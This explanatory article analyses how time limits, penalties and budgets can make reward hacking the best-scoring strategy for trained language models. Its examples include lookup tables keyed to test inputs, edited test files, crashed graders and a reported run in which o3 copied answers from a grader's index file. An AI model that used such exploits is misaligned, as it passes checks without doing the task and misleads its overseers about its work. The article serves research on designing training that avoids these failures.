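# How added constraints can induce reward hacking by making the intended task harder

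## What reward hacking is and what counts as an added constraint

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high reward without doing the task its designer wanted done. In the best-known case, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, recounts that the boat's designers had assumed a high score would mean a finished race. Designers often add constraints to a training objective, such as requiring a program to run within a second, an answer to be short, or a translated image to translate back into the original. These constraints are one suspected cause of reward hacking, because they can make the task harder to do properly. If a constraint leaves some improper way of scoring just as easy, training may drift towards that instead.

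### Reward, policy and the intended task

Suppose a language model is told to write a function that counts how many pairs in a list of whole numbers add up to zero. The model can open a file of five tests, each a list with its correct count. A script runs the function on the five lists and gives a reward of 1 if all five answers match, and 0 otherwise.

A model's *policy* is its rule for acting, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text, so the policy determines how likely the model is to write any given program. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts, the script scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely next time.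 This is a form of *optimisation*, which Skalse and colleagues use to mean a search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends to increase reward, but isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

The *intended task* is to write a function that counts pairs correctly on any list, but the reward measures only agreement with five known answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early account of the problem, explains that designers reward a partial measure of the task because they have no perfect one. It also cites Goodhart's law, on which a measure that tracks the task well may stop doing so once a system optimises hard for it.

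Researchers often write the gap as a difference between the *proxy reward* that training uses and the *true reward* that it would ideally use. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both can be computed exactly. The model gets some source numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The proxy reward is 1 when the accompanying test file returns True. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 when the expression solves the original puzzle. Since the model can edit both the puzzle file and the test file, it can change the target to a number it has already reached, or rewrite the test so that everything passes. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

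### Exploits and side channels

An *intended solution* earns the reward by doing the intended task, which in the coding task means writing a function that counts pairs. An *exploit* earns the reward without doing the task, and *reward hacking* is earning reward through an exploit. The simplest exploit here is a lookup table made of five if-statements, each of which checks for one of the test lists and returns the count printed beside it.

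*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts the exploits of tool-using models into six classes, and the lookup table belongs to the class called special-casing. A model could also rewrite the scoring script (tampering) or copy the answers from a file that the designer left accessible (leakage). It could get nearly empty output past a lax parser, fake the intermediate files that a multi-step task requires, or crash the grader to try to avoid a low score.

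The file left nearby is a *side channel*, a route for information or influence that the designer did not intend and the constraint does not cover. One of Thaman's tasks contains such a file. The model has to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte server log, which takes about eight tool calls when done as intended. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 listed the directory, found an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the identifiers out in two calls. The answer was correct, and Thaman scores the run as both a success and an exploit. It would not count as a hack under the definition in *Countdown-Code*, which requires a wrong answer. The *hack rate*, the share of attempts that use an exploit, therefore has a slightly different meaning in different studies.

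Hidden tests don't fully settle what is a hack either. The designer could hold back fifty more lists and see whether the function fails on them, but a genuine attempt with a bug can also pass five tests and fail the sixth. When Khalifa and colleagues moved on to ordinary programming problems, they had a second language model inspect the code. It flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could pass only those tests.

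A closely related term is *specification gaming*. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. Thaman treats this as the broader term and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring apparatus. Dharna and colleagues instead distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments, but one of their examples shows that the classification can depend on which of the two the researchers fix. In a StarCraft II combat simulation, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, so the game's competent built-in player took over the fighting. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flawed environment because the researchers repaired the environment, and they note that it would have counted as a flawed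 reward if the researchers had changed the reward instead. The distinction between specification gaming and reward hacking does not affect the question of constraints, so the two terms can be used interchangeably here.

### Three kinds of constraint

A *constraint* is any requirement on the solution that the designer adds to the original reward. It can be a hard limit, a penalty or a tighter budget, and the designer could add any of these to the coding task.

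A *hard constraint* is a requirement that a solution must meet to earn any reward. For example, the function must now answer every test within one second, or the attempt scores 0. If one of the five lists contains a million numbers, the obvious function runs out of time, because it compares every number with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A function that goes through the list once and keeps a tally of the numbers already seen finishes in time. The limit therefore rules out one intended solution and leaves another that the model is less likely to write. The lookup table also meets the limit, because it can identify the long list by its length and return the answer at once.

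A *penalty* subtracts from the reward when a solution breaks a requirement or uses up a resource. Say the script takes off 0.1 for every thousand words of reasoning that the model writes before it submits. A model that needs four thousand words to work out the one-pass method earns 0.6. If it copies the five answers after five hundred words, it earns 0.95. Both attempts earned 1 before the penalty and both are still allowed, but copying now earns more.

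A tighter budget limits what the model may use while it works but doesn't change the scoring rule. For example, a model that could run its draft code twenty times before submitting may now run it only twice. Every program that earned 1 before still earns 1, but the model is less likely to write a correct program because it needs runs to find bugs, while it can still copy answers without running anything. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in the word-guessing game Wordle, where harder levels allow fewer guesses but a hidden copy of the solution and a bug in the game's logic remain available to the model at every level.

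In this scheme, a "time limit" is a hard limit on the solution if it restricts how long the finished function may run, and a budget if it restricts how long the model may work. Such a budget can make an acceptable solution unreachable in practice.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that all such devices act on different quantities, and that what each one guarantees depends on the quantity it controls. Its example is a cap on edits to a prompt, which limits how much the wording changes. A person can see that change by reading the prompt, but finding out how much the model's behaviour changes requires testing. Similarly, the one-second rule controls running time, and a function can be fast without counting any pairs.

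### The claim and its conditions

The claim is that adding a constraint can raise the hack rate above what the same training would have produced without it. For that to happen through the mechanism at issue, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The constraint makes the intended solution harder to reach.
2. It burdens the exploit less than it burdens the intended solution.
3. The optimiser can find the exploit.

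A constraint can make the intended task harder in two ways. It may lower the score that honest work can earn, as the penalty on reasoning does, or it may leave that score unchanged but make honest successes rarer among the model's attempts, as the cut from twenty runs to two does. Rarer successes matter in reinforcement learning because the update can only strengthen behavior the model has produced.

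Whether a constraint hinders the exploit less than the intended solution depends on the exploit as much as on the constraint. Suppose the designer caps the program at twenty lines. With five tests, the lookup table fits easily. With five thousand tests, it runs to thousands of lines while the one-pass function still takes about six, so the same cap rules out the exploit but still allows the intended solution. A rule that blocks the model from opening or changing the test file is also a constraint, and it hinders almost nothing but exploits. The claim is therefore not an argument against constraints in general.

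A constraint can induce reward hacking only if the optimiser can find the exploit. If no attempt ever contains a lookup table, no update can favour lookup tables, and a constraint that blocks the intended solution just leaves the model with a low reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. A constraint that is harmless with a weak model might therefore induce hacking in a stronger one, although the stronger model may also be better at the intended solution, which would make hacking less likely.

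Even with all the conditions in place the shift is only possible, not certain. The model may learn the one-pass method anyway.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

Sometimes the model games the constraint itself. *LIFT* (2026) describes an instruction-following reward in which an automatic checker returns 1 if a response meets every constraint attached to the prompt and 1/256 if it does not. The checker never tests whether the response answers the question. One prompt requires quotations nested at least three deep, so a string of nested quotation marks with no answer in it can get the full reward. The designer wrote or checked that requirement badly, and a better checker would fix the problem. The one-second rule in the coding task, by contrast, measures exactly what the designer intended, and the lookup table exploits a weakness that was already in the tests.

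The other claim is that when a designer forbids one exploit, the model finds a similar one, a pattern named in the title of Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. For instance, if the script rejects programs with the five answers typed into them, the model may write a program that reads the answers from the test file. That ban blocks an exploit, whereas the constraints discussed here make the intended solution harder, and the designer may have had no exploit in mind when adding them.

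### Where the claim comes from

No single work seems to state the full claim, with a constraint added during training and all the conditions specified. Its parts come from several areas of research.

Relative difficulty already appears as a factor in collections of specification gaming examples. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly difficult, and the arm flipped it over instead. In the StarCraft II case, Dharna and colleagues similarly explain that controlling each unit precisely and coordinating units are both harder to learn than walking off the edge of the area. In both cases, however, the difficulty was part of the original task rather than the result of an added constraint.

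*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) proposes that easier problems may delay reward hacking because they give the training process more correct answers to reinforce. By the same reasoning, a constraint that makes problems harder should lead to reward hacking sooner, but this is an inference from the proposal and would need its own test.

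Researchers have also studied language-model agents that break safety rules when the permitted way to finish a task is blocked. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, list strict time limits, step budgets, missing funds and failing tools among the causes. They argue that this is not reward hacking because it occurs even when the designer has specified the goal and the rules perfectly. The distinction seems less clear than they suggest. If the agent's score rewards finishing the job and ignores the rules, then breaking a rule to finish is an exploit in the sense used here. As in the coding task, the obstacle in their cases blocks the compliant action and leaves the forbidden one open.

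Thaman comes closest to the full claim. He proposes that reward hacking emerges when exploits are simpler than honest solutions "under the agent's effective search process", which covers both the comparison of difficulty and the need to find the exploit. His benchmark pairs each standard task with a hard variant that has tighter time and memory budgets and stricter output format rules, but the same available exploits. The hard variants also have two to ten times as much data, along with decoys and hidden checks, so constraints are not the only source of added difficulty. Because he tests finished models, a model that turns to an exploit when its budget shrinks shows only how its existing policy responds to difficulty. The claim about training is that a constraint changes the policy itself by changing which attempts earn the reward.

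## How a constraint can make the exploit the best-scoring solution

In optimisation theory, a constraint's *shadow price* is how much the best attainable reward falls when the constraint tightens by one unit. If the shadow price is higher for intended solutions than for exploits, tightening the constraint shrinks the intended solutions' lead, and with enough tightening an exploit may score best. This assumes the optimiser always finds the best-scoring solution, which real training does not guarantee.

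### Feasible sets, multipliers and shadow prices

Suppose the designer of the pair-counting task sets a time limit, and an attempt that exceeds it earns nothing. Each minute of honest work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of passing the tests, up to a maximum of 80% at forty minutes. A pass earns 1, so forty minutes of honest work earns 0.8 on average. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

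The textbook appendix *Optimization Problems* defines a solution as *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, and the *feasible set* as the set of all such solutions. Cutting the budget from forty minutes to twenty removes solutions from this set and adds none, so the best reward cannot rise. A constraint is *active* at a solution that uses the whole allowance and *inactive* at one that uses less. The forty-minute budget is active for an honest attempt that takes all forty minutes, but inactive for an attempt that copies the answers in one minute.

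The *Lagrangian* is a formula that replaces the limit with a price. Let x stand for a solution, r(x) for its expected reward and u(x) for the minutes it uses. If the designer removes c minutes from the forty-minute budget, the Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = r(x) − λ[u(x) − (40 − c)]

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. A solution loses λ for every minute over the limit and gains λ for every minute under it. Textbooks such as *Lagrange Duality* usually minimise an objective instead of maximising a reward, so some of their signs are reversed.

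The multiplier turns out to equal the shadow price. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, an online textbook chapter, derives this for a constraint that the solution meets exactly. In the notation used here, the argument has three steps:

1. At the best solution, a small change in x no longer raises L. The slope of r must therefore equal λ times the slope of u, or r′(x) = λu′(x).
2. The best solution uses the whole budget, so u(x) = 40 − c. Removing another minute lowers u(x) by one, which means that u′(x) · x′(c) = −1, where x′(c) is how fast the best solution changes as c grows.
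3. The best reward changes at the rate r′(x) · x′(c). By step 1 this equals λu′(x) · x′(c), and by step 2 that equals −λ.

Each minute removed therefore lowers the best reward by λ. In the example, λ is 0.02 for any budget under forty minutes. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the name "shadow price" using a firm with a limited stock of raw material. The material's shadow price is the most the firm would pay for one more unit, because that is the extra profit the unit would bring.

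An inactive constraint has a shadow price of zero. If the budget were sixty minutes, an honest attempt would leave twenty unused, and cutting the budget to fifty-nine would not lower its score. The general rule, *complementary slackness*, is that the multiplier times the unused allowance is zero at the best solution. *Lagrange Duality* sets out the conditions under which this rule holds.

### When tightening favours the exploit

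Let H(c) be the highest expected reward from any intended solution after the designer removes c minutes, and let E(c) be the highest from any exploit under the same limit. H and E come from separate optimisation problems, so each has its own shadow price, which is the reward lost per minute removed. If these are λ for H and μ for E, the intended solution's lead, H(c) − E(c), shrinks by λ − μ for each minute removed.

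Tightening the constraint therefore favours the exploit exactly when λ is greater than μ. If the two are equal, both solutions lose the same amount and the lead does not change. If μ is greater, tightening favours the intended solution. For example, a twenty-line cap does this when the only exploit is a lookup table for five thousand tests.

A constraint that favours the exploit makes it the best-scoring solution only where E(c) exceeds H(c). An intended solution that starts far ahead can lose reward faster than the exploit and still score higher.

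Suppose the exploit in the example is to copy the answers, which takes a minute and passes 90% of the time. Reviewers catch some of the copying and deduct reward for it, an average of 0.3 per attempt, so the exploit earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. Cutting the time budget from forty minutes to twenty halves the honest pass rate, from 80% to 40%, but doesn't affect the exploit, which now earns more than honest work.

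| Time budget | Intended solution | Exploit, if the limit doesn't affect it | Exploit, if the limit also slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 minutes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With thirty minutes, the honest solution passes 60% of the time, and both solutions have an expected score of 0.6. With any less time, the exploit has the higher expected score, even though the exploit itself hasn't changed.

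The last column shows what happens if copying takes time too, perhaps because the model has to search for the answer file. Suppose the twenty-minute limit cuts the exploit's pass rate from 90% to 50%. The expected penalty is still 0.3, so the exploit is worth 0.2, and the intended solution is best again at 0.4. Both solutions have lost 0.4, so the intended one still leads by 0.2. A designer who measures only how much harder the task has become therefore can't tell which solution will score best.

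The training reward can also mislead. When the limit doesn't affect the exploit, the highest reward available from any solution falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as the budget shrinks from forty minutes to thirty, then stays at 0.6 as long as at least one minute remains. The shadow price for the whole problem drops from 0.02 to zero at thirty minutes. Someone watching only the reward would see that tightening the limit no longer lowers it, but not that the exploit has replaced the honest solution as the best-scoring one.

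### What the derivation assumes

The three-step argument uses derivatives, so it works only if everything changes smoothly. *Optimization with an equality constraint* assumes that the best solution is not at the edge of the range of possible solutions, that the constraint has a non-zero slope there, and that the solution and its multiplier vary differentiably with the limit. The theorem in *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* also requires exactly one best solution and one multiplier for every limit. The combined problem would not meet that requirement at thirty minutes, where the intended solution and the exploit tie. This is one reason to treat H and E as separate problems.

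Under a limit on how long the finished function may run, the best reward from a correct function stays at 1 until the limit falls below the running time of the fastest correct function, then drops to 0. The shadow price is zero on both sides of the drop and undefined at the drop, so it would capture none of the loss. The example avoids most of this difficulty by using the average reward of an honest attempt instead of the reward of one finished program. A model's chance of writing a correct program can decline gradually as its budget shrinks, even though each program either passes or fails. The average also reflects constraints that make honest successes rarer without ruling them out.

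A designer can make this comparison without derivatives by measuring H and E under the loose limit and again under the tight one, and seeing which has fallen more. The result also holds when H and E change in jumps rather than smoothly, except that H may then drop from above E to below it without the two being equal at any limit.

Even where a shadow price exists, it describes only the effect of a small change in the limit. Under *strong duality*, the best value of the original problem equals the best bound that Lagrange multipliers can give. Cheng, in *CSE203B Convex Optimization*, shows that in this case, tightening the limit by t units lowers the best achievable reward by at least λt, however large t is. According to *Lagrange Duality*, strong duality usually but not always holds for convex problems, in which (roughly) any blend of two feasible solutions is also feasible and scores at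 least as well as the same blend of their rewards.

This gives a bound on when the switch must come. If the limit doesn't affect the exploit, the intended solution has lost its lead by the time the designer has removed

t = (H − E) / λ

minutes, where H, E and λ are the values at the starting limit. Just inside the forty-minute budget, that is 0.2 / 0.02, or ten minutes. The switch comes at exactly ten minutes here because each lost minute costs the same. If the later minutes of honest work were worth less than the earlier ones, the first cuts would be cheap and the following ones increasingly expensive, and the switch would come sooner than the first few cuts suggest. The proof in *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* implies that costs never run the other way in a convex problem, because each unit of tightening costs at least as much as the one before. No such guarantee covers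 a set of computer programs, so in practice the bound is a guide at best.

### Penalties and the option of paying

Under a hard constraint, the model can earn reward either by solving the task as intended within the limit or by using an exploit. If the constraint is a penalty instead, the model can also solve the task properly, exceed the limit and accept a lower reward.

Suppose that running past twenty minutes now subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward instead of cancelling it. Honest work that takes the full forty minutes then earns 0.8 minus the penalty, while an honest attempt that stops at twenty minutes still earns 0.4 and the exploit still earns 0.6. With a penalty of 0.1, the best choice is to overrun, which earns 0.7. The model does the intended task, although the constraint has failed to shorten the work. With a penalty of 0.3, overrunning earns only 0.5, and the exploit becomes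 the best choice. A designer who saw the model ignoring the limit and tripled the penalty would therefore have induced reward hacking. In this example, no penalty can make honest work within the limit the best choice, because it always earns less than the exploit.

Many penalties grow with the size of the violation. For these, the shadow price, or multiplier, shows how large the penalty per unit of violation must be for honest work to stay within the limit. *Optimization with an equality constraint* describes a firm that must by law use equal amounts of two inputs, though it would earn more with an unequal mix. An inspector offers to overlook a small violation in return for a bribe. The most the firm would pay is the size of the violation times the multiplier, because that is the extra profit from breaking the rule. In the example the multiplier is one third, so the firm would pay up to a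 third of a unit of money for each unit of violation.

A penalty for running over the limit works like the inspector's price. In the coding task, each extra minute of honest work adds 0.02 to the score, so stopping on time scores better only if the penalty is above 0.02 a minute. But an honest attempt that uses all forty minutes runs twenty minutes over, so a penalty of 0.01 a minute lowers its score by 0.2 to 0.6, the same as the exploit's. Above that rate, the exploit scores best. If a designer kept raising the rate until the overruns stopped, the model would therefore start hacking at half the rate needed to make it work honestly within the limit.

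Some penalties apply from the first unit, like the one on reasoning length in the previous section. If the intended solution uses 40 minutes and the exploit uses 1, the intended solution's penalty is larger by 39 times the rate per minute. The exploit therefore erases the intended solution's original lead of 0.2 when the rate reaches 0.2 / 39, or about 0.005 per minute. A smaller lead would disappear at a lower rate. In the reasoning-length example, both solutions earned 1 before the penalty, so any positive rate made copying the best-scoring solution.

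The designer can also raise the expected penalty on the exploit, by catching it more often or deducting more. With a forty-minute budget, an expected penalty above 0.1 keeps the exploit's expected score below 0.8. With a twenty-minute budget, the expected penalty must exceed 0.5 to keep that score below 0.4. Halving the time makes the required penalty five times as large, so 0.3 is no longer enough.

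### When no intended solution is feasible

A constraint may be so tight that no intended solution can meet it. Suppose the finished function must run within one second, but the test list is now so long that the fastest correct function takes a second and a half. When a maximisation problem has no feasible solution, its best value is usually defined as minus infinity (*Optimization Problems* gives the equivalent for minimisation, plus infinity). In training, a failed attempt typically earns 0 instead, so H is 0.

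The lookup table still runs in time, so this exploit is the optimiser's solution to the problem. With a 90% pass rate, it remains the best-scoring solution until its expected penalty reaches 0.9. Once H is 0, tightening the constraint further can't lower the honest score, and only changing the exploit or the requirement can alter the outcome.

In other cases, no solution of any kind meets the requirements. For instance, one rule may limit a response to 100 words while another requires at least 150 words of quotation. If these are hard constraints, every response scores 0 and the optimiser has no basis for choosing between them. If they are penalties, the result depends on the multipliers the designer sets.

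*Dual ascent* is a common way to set these multipliers and is often used in constrained reinforcement learning. After each round, the procedure raises a multiplier in proportion to how far the solution broke the constraint, or lowers it, though never below zero, if the solution met the constraint with room to spare. If some solution can meet the constraint, the multiplier rises until compliance is worthwhile and then, under suitable conditions, settles.

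Because the two rules conflict, the multipliers can't settle. A response of L words, q of them quoted, exceeds the 100-word limit by L − 100 and falls short of the 150-word quotation requirement by 150 − q. These violations add up to L − q + 50. The quotation is part of the response, so L is at least q, and the total violation is at least 50 for every possible response. With a step size of 0.001, the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.05 every round, reaching at least 50 after a thousand rounds and at least 50,000 after a million.

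The same argument works for convex problems in general. If no solution satisfies all the constraints, some weighting of the constraints gives every solution a total violation above a fixed positive amount. Each step of dual ascent then moves the multipliers further in the direction of that weighting, and they grow without bound as long as the step sizes don't shrink too quickly.

As the multipliers grow, the original reward matters less. A difference of 1 in reward is large when the penalty is 0.01 per word of violation and negligible when it is 25. For convex problems, the average of the solutions found during optimization approaches one that breaks the constraints as little as possible, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared violations. For the two rules, that solution is a 125-word response made up entirely of quotation, which misses each requirement by 25 words. It leaves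 no room to answer the user's question, so the intended task is lost even though the model has found no exploit.

If an exploit exists, the growing multipliers will favour it. Suppose the length checker ignores footnotes, so a model can satisfy both rules by moving the quotation into one. To discourage this, the designer attaches a fixed expected penalty of 5 to the trick, while the reward is at most 1. Even if the exploit earns the full reward, it scores −4. If both multipliers equal λ, every response without the trick loses at least 50λ, so it scores at most 1 − 50λ. Once λ passes 0.1, the exploit scores higher than all of them. A larger fixed penalty would only delay this, because the penalty on the other responses keeps growing. The designer can prevent it by capping the multipliers, which turns the constraints into ordinary penalties, or by noticing that the rules conflict and changing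 one.

### Forbidding exploits one at a time

On Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the *nearest unblocked strategy* as a cycle. An AI system settles on the behaviour that scores best under its current objective, and the programmers find that behaviour undesirable. They add a penalty for it, and the system behaves acceptably for a time. Then the system becomes more capable and gains more options. The new best option is very similar to the old one, changed just enough to avoid the penalty.

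His main example is a system whose goal is to produce human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-unit penalty for doing that. It then plans to use cocaine, and once the programmers have penalised the known drugs, it plans to develop a new one. Later versions plan to pay people to administer heroin, or to advertise it so that people take it voluntarily. The programmers block each plan until the system is capable enough to prevent further changes to its objective. It then finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

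Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for this pattern. The system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that a close substitute for a blocked plan serves that goal in the same way. The domain must be too complicated for the programmers to list every substitute, unlike noughts and crosses, where they could check all nine squares. The objective must also lack an exact definition of what the programmers value. Chess programmers don't have to keep patching their program's definition of good play, because the rules specify exactly which final positions are wins.

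The happiness example is a thought experiment, but something similar happened with Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back part of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament's directors slowed such swaps from 1982, but in Lenat's account the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. For example, a damaged ship could now sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

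In the Arbital discussion below Yudkowsky's argument, a commenter he addresses as Paul agrees that a system that maximises some quantity minus ad hoc penalties would be unworkable, but doubts that sensible developers would build one. Yudkowsky replies that they may disagree about whether advanced systems will search for the maximum of anything over a rich set of options. He expects that they will.

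Stuart Armstrong suggests that a system should treat the patches as examples and infer the general rule behind them. He imagines a cleaning robot that hurries and knocks over a white vase. The programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one, then a red one. From the growing list of bans, the robot should infer that the rule is probably not to break vases at all. Armstrong hopes that a system with enough varied patches might infer restrictions that nobody had written down. He leaves open whether this can work, and notes that the system might learn to manipulate the person who supplies the patches.

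In the vase case, the intended rule is easy to infer because it is simpler than the list of colours. But sometimes the unintended rule is simpler. If a person gives the reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit every example and be simpler than the rule the person had in mind.

Each patch in Yudkowsky's cycle or Armstrong's proposal removes the highest-scoring exploit, which lowers E to the value of the next one and leaves H unchanged. The constraints in the main claim instead lower H and leave E unchanged. Yudkowsky's cycle starts after an undesirable option has become best, and a constraint on the intended solution can cause this.

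The two problems can make each other worse. Suppose the coding task has three exploits, which score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.45. With a forty-minute budget, honest work scores 0.8, more than any of them, so the designer doesn't need to forbid them. Cutting the budget to twenty minutes lowers the score for honest work to 0.4, below all three. The designer would then have to find and block every exploit, and Yudkowsky's argument gives reasons to expect that some would escape notice. Raising the budget above thirty minutes would make honest work the best-scoring option again without the designer having to identify any exploits.

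A ban on exploits can also constrain the intended solution if it is too broad. In the happiness example, the programmers' ban on giving people drugs against their will needs an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. In the coding task, a rule against stored values would reject the lookup table, but also a legitimate function that uses a precomputed table to save time. Yudkowsky's preferred alternative, letting a system use only strategies that people have approved, carries the same risk. If the approved list omits the only practical legitimate method and mistakenly includes a single exploit, that exploit is the best-scoring solution left.

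## How training comes to find the exploit

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior the model already tries, so a model may never learn an exploit even if it is the best-scoring solution. How quickly a model learns an exploit depends on how often it tries the exploit and how well its attempts at the intended task score. A constraint that makes those attempts succeed less often can therefore make the model learn the exploit faster, even if the exploit itself stays the same.

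### A policy with two strategies

The simplest model of this is a policy that picks the exploit with probability p_e and honest work with probability p_h = 1 − p_e. The average rewards are r_e for the exploit and r_h for honest work. A *softmax* policy keeps a score for each strategy, θ_e and θ_h, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_e = exp(θ_e) / [exp(θ_e) + exp(θ_h)]

It follows that the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, or ln(p_e/p_h) = θ_e − θ_h.

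*Policy gradient* methods move each score in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward, p_e r_e + p_h r_h. The exact version averages over every possible attempt instead of a sample, and takes infinitely small steps. The derivation is short:

1. A small increase in θ_e raises p_e at the rate p_e p_h and lowers p_h at the same rate. The average reward therefore changes at the rate p_e p_h (r_e − r_h), which is also how fast θ_e moves.
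2. By the same argument, θ_h moves at the rate −p_e p_h (r_e − r_h).
3. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the log-odds:

d/dt ln(p_e/p_h) = 2 p_e p_h (r_e − r_h)

Training makes the exploit more common whenever r_e is greater than r_h, the switching condition from the previous section. In that section's example, the exploit becomes less common under the forty-minute budget and more common under the twenty-minute one.

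Shadow prices leave out the other factor, p_e p_h. This factor is 0.25 when the two strategies are equally likely, about 0.01 when the exploit makes up 1% of attempts, and about 0.001 when it is 0.1% of attempts. A rare exploit therefore spreads slowly at first, then much faster as it becomes common.

When p_e starts small, the exploit takes roughly 1 / [2 p_e (r_e − r_h)] units of training time to reach half of all attempts. With the twenty-minute budget, the reward gap, r_e − r_h, is 0.2. The exact solution is about 270 units for an exploit that starts at 1% of attempts and about 2,530 for one that starts at 0.1%. If the designer tightens the budget until honest work earns nothing, the gap grows to 0.6 and the exploit that starts at 1% needs only about 90 units. So even when the exploit already scores best, tightening a constraint further can raise the hack rate in a run of fixed length.

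Real training uses sampled attempts and finite steps, so it doesn't follow this equation exactly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also derives its theory for exact gradient flow, but trains its models with ordinary sampled updates. In one set of runs, exploits rose from 56.2% of responses to 97.8%, while correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run used only 320 sampled responses, and all five repetitions moved in the same direction. The exploit was already common when these runs began, and the equation predicts fast change under that condition.

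### A group of eight attempts

Many recent language-model runs use *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

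Suppose one of eight attempts at the coding task is an exploit that earns 1, and the other seven are honest. If four of the honest attempts succeed, five of the eight earn 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so the exploit and the four honest successes each get an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484, or about 0.77. If no honest attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the exploit's advantage is about 2.65 and it is the only attempt that the update strengthens.

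This happens more often when the task is harder. If each honest attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all seven fail is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all seven fail rises to 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

| Honest successes out of seven | Exploit's advantage | Probability at a 50% success rate | Probability at a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0.8% | 70% |
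| 1 | 1.73 | 5.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 0 | 0.8% | almost 0 |

The exploit's advantage, averaged over every possible number of honest successes, is about 0.93 at the 50% success rate and 2.35 at the 5% rate. A constraint that cut the success rate from 50% to 5% would give each sampled exploit about two and a half times as much weight in training, on average.

It would also slow down honest learning. If eight honest attempts all fail, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a 5% success rate, this happens in about 66% of the groups that contain no exploit. At 50%, fewer than 1% of such groups are uninformative. The two-strategy equation leaves out this effect because it treats honest work as a single strategy with a fixed reward. In real training, the update can strengthen the honest methods that worked and weaken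 those that failed, which raises r_h over time.

GRPO also compares attempts within one problem, so an exploit that scores worse than honest work across the whole dataset can still be reinforced on the hardest problems, where it may score better. The habit may then carry over to easier problems. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) simulated this by tracking the log-odds of correct, hacking and other responses on each problem, and letting a reinforced hack on one problem raise the odds of hacking on the rest. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they predicted when a model with 4 billion would start hacking in at least half its attempts. Their typical error in predicting the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model.

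In their 325 training runs on programming problems, the onset of hacking also varied when the problems and the reward stayed the same. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the 50% mark than models that had hacked less. More attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, as one would expect when an exploit is rare. If it appears in 0.1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.8% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has about a 6% chance.

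Deng and colleagues also found that putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few correct attempts are left to compete with the hacks. The GRPO calculation supports this explanation, but they did not test it separately. The four orderings they chose using the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orderings.

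### How rare an exploit can be

The equation implies that a rare exploit spreads slowly but is still unsafe to ignore. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, which sells AI training infrastructure, tested this with planted exploits. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and added a hidden bonus whenever the story contained a chosen word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

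Rarity slowed the exploit less than exact policy gradient would predict. "Copper" was five times rarer than "midnight" at the start but took two and a half times as long, rather than the predicted five or so. This is possibly because common training algorithms rescale their updates, so a small gradient doesn't always mean a small step. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a forest story.

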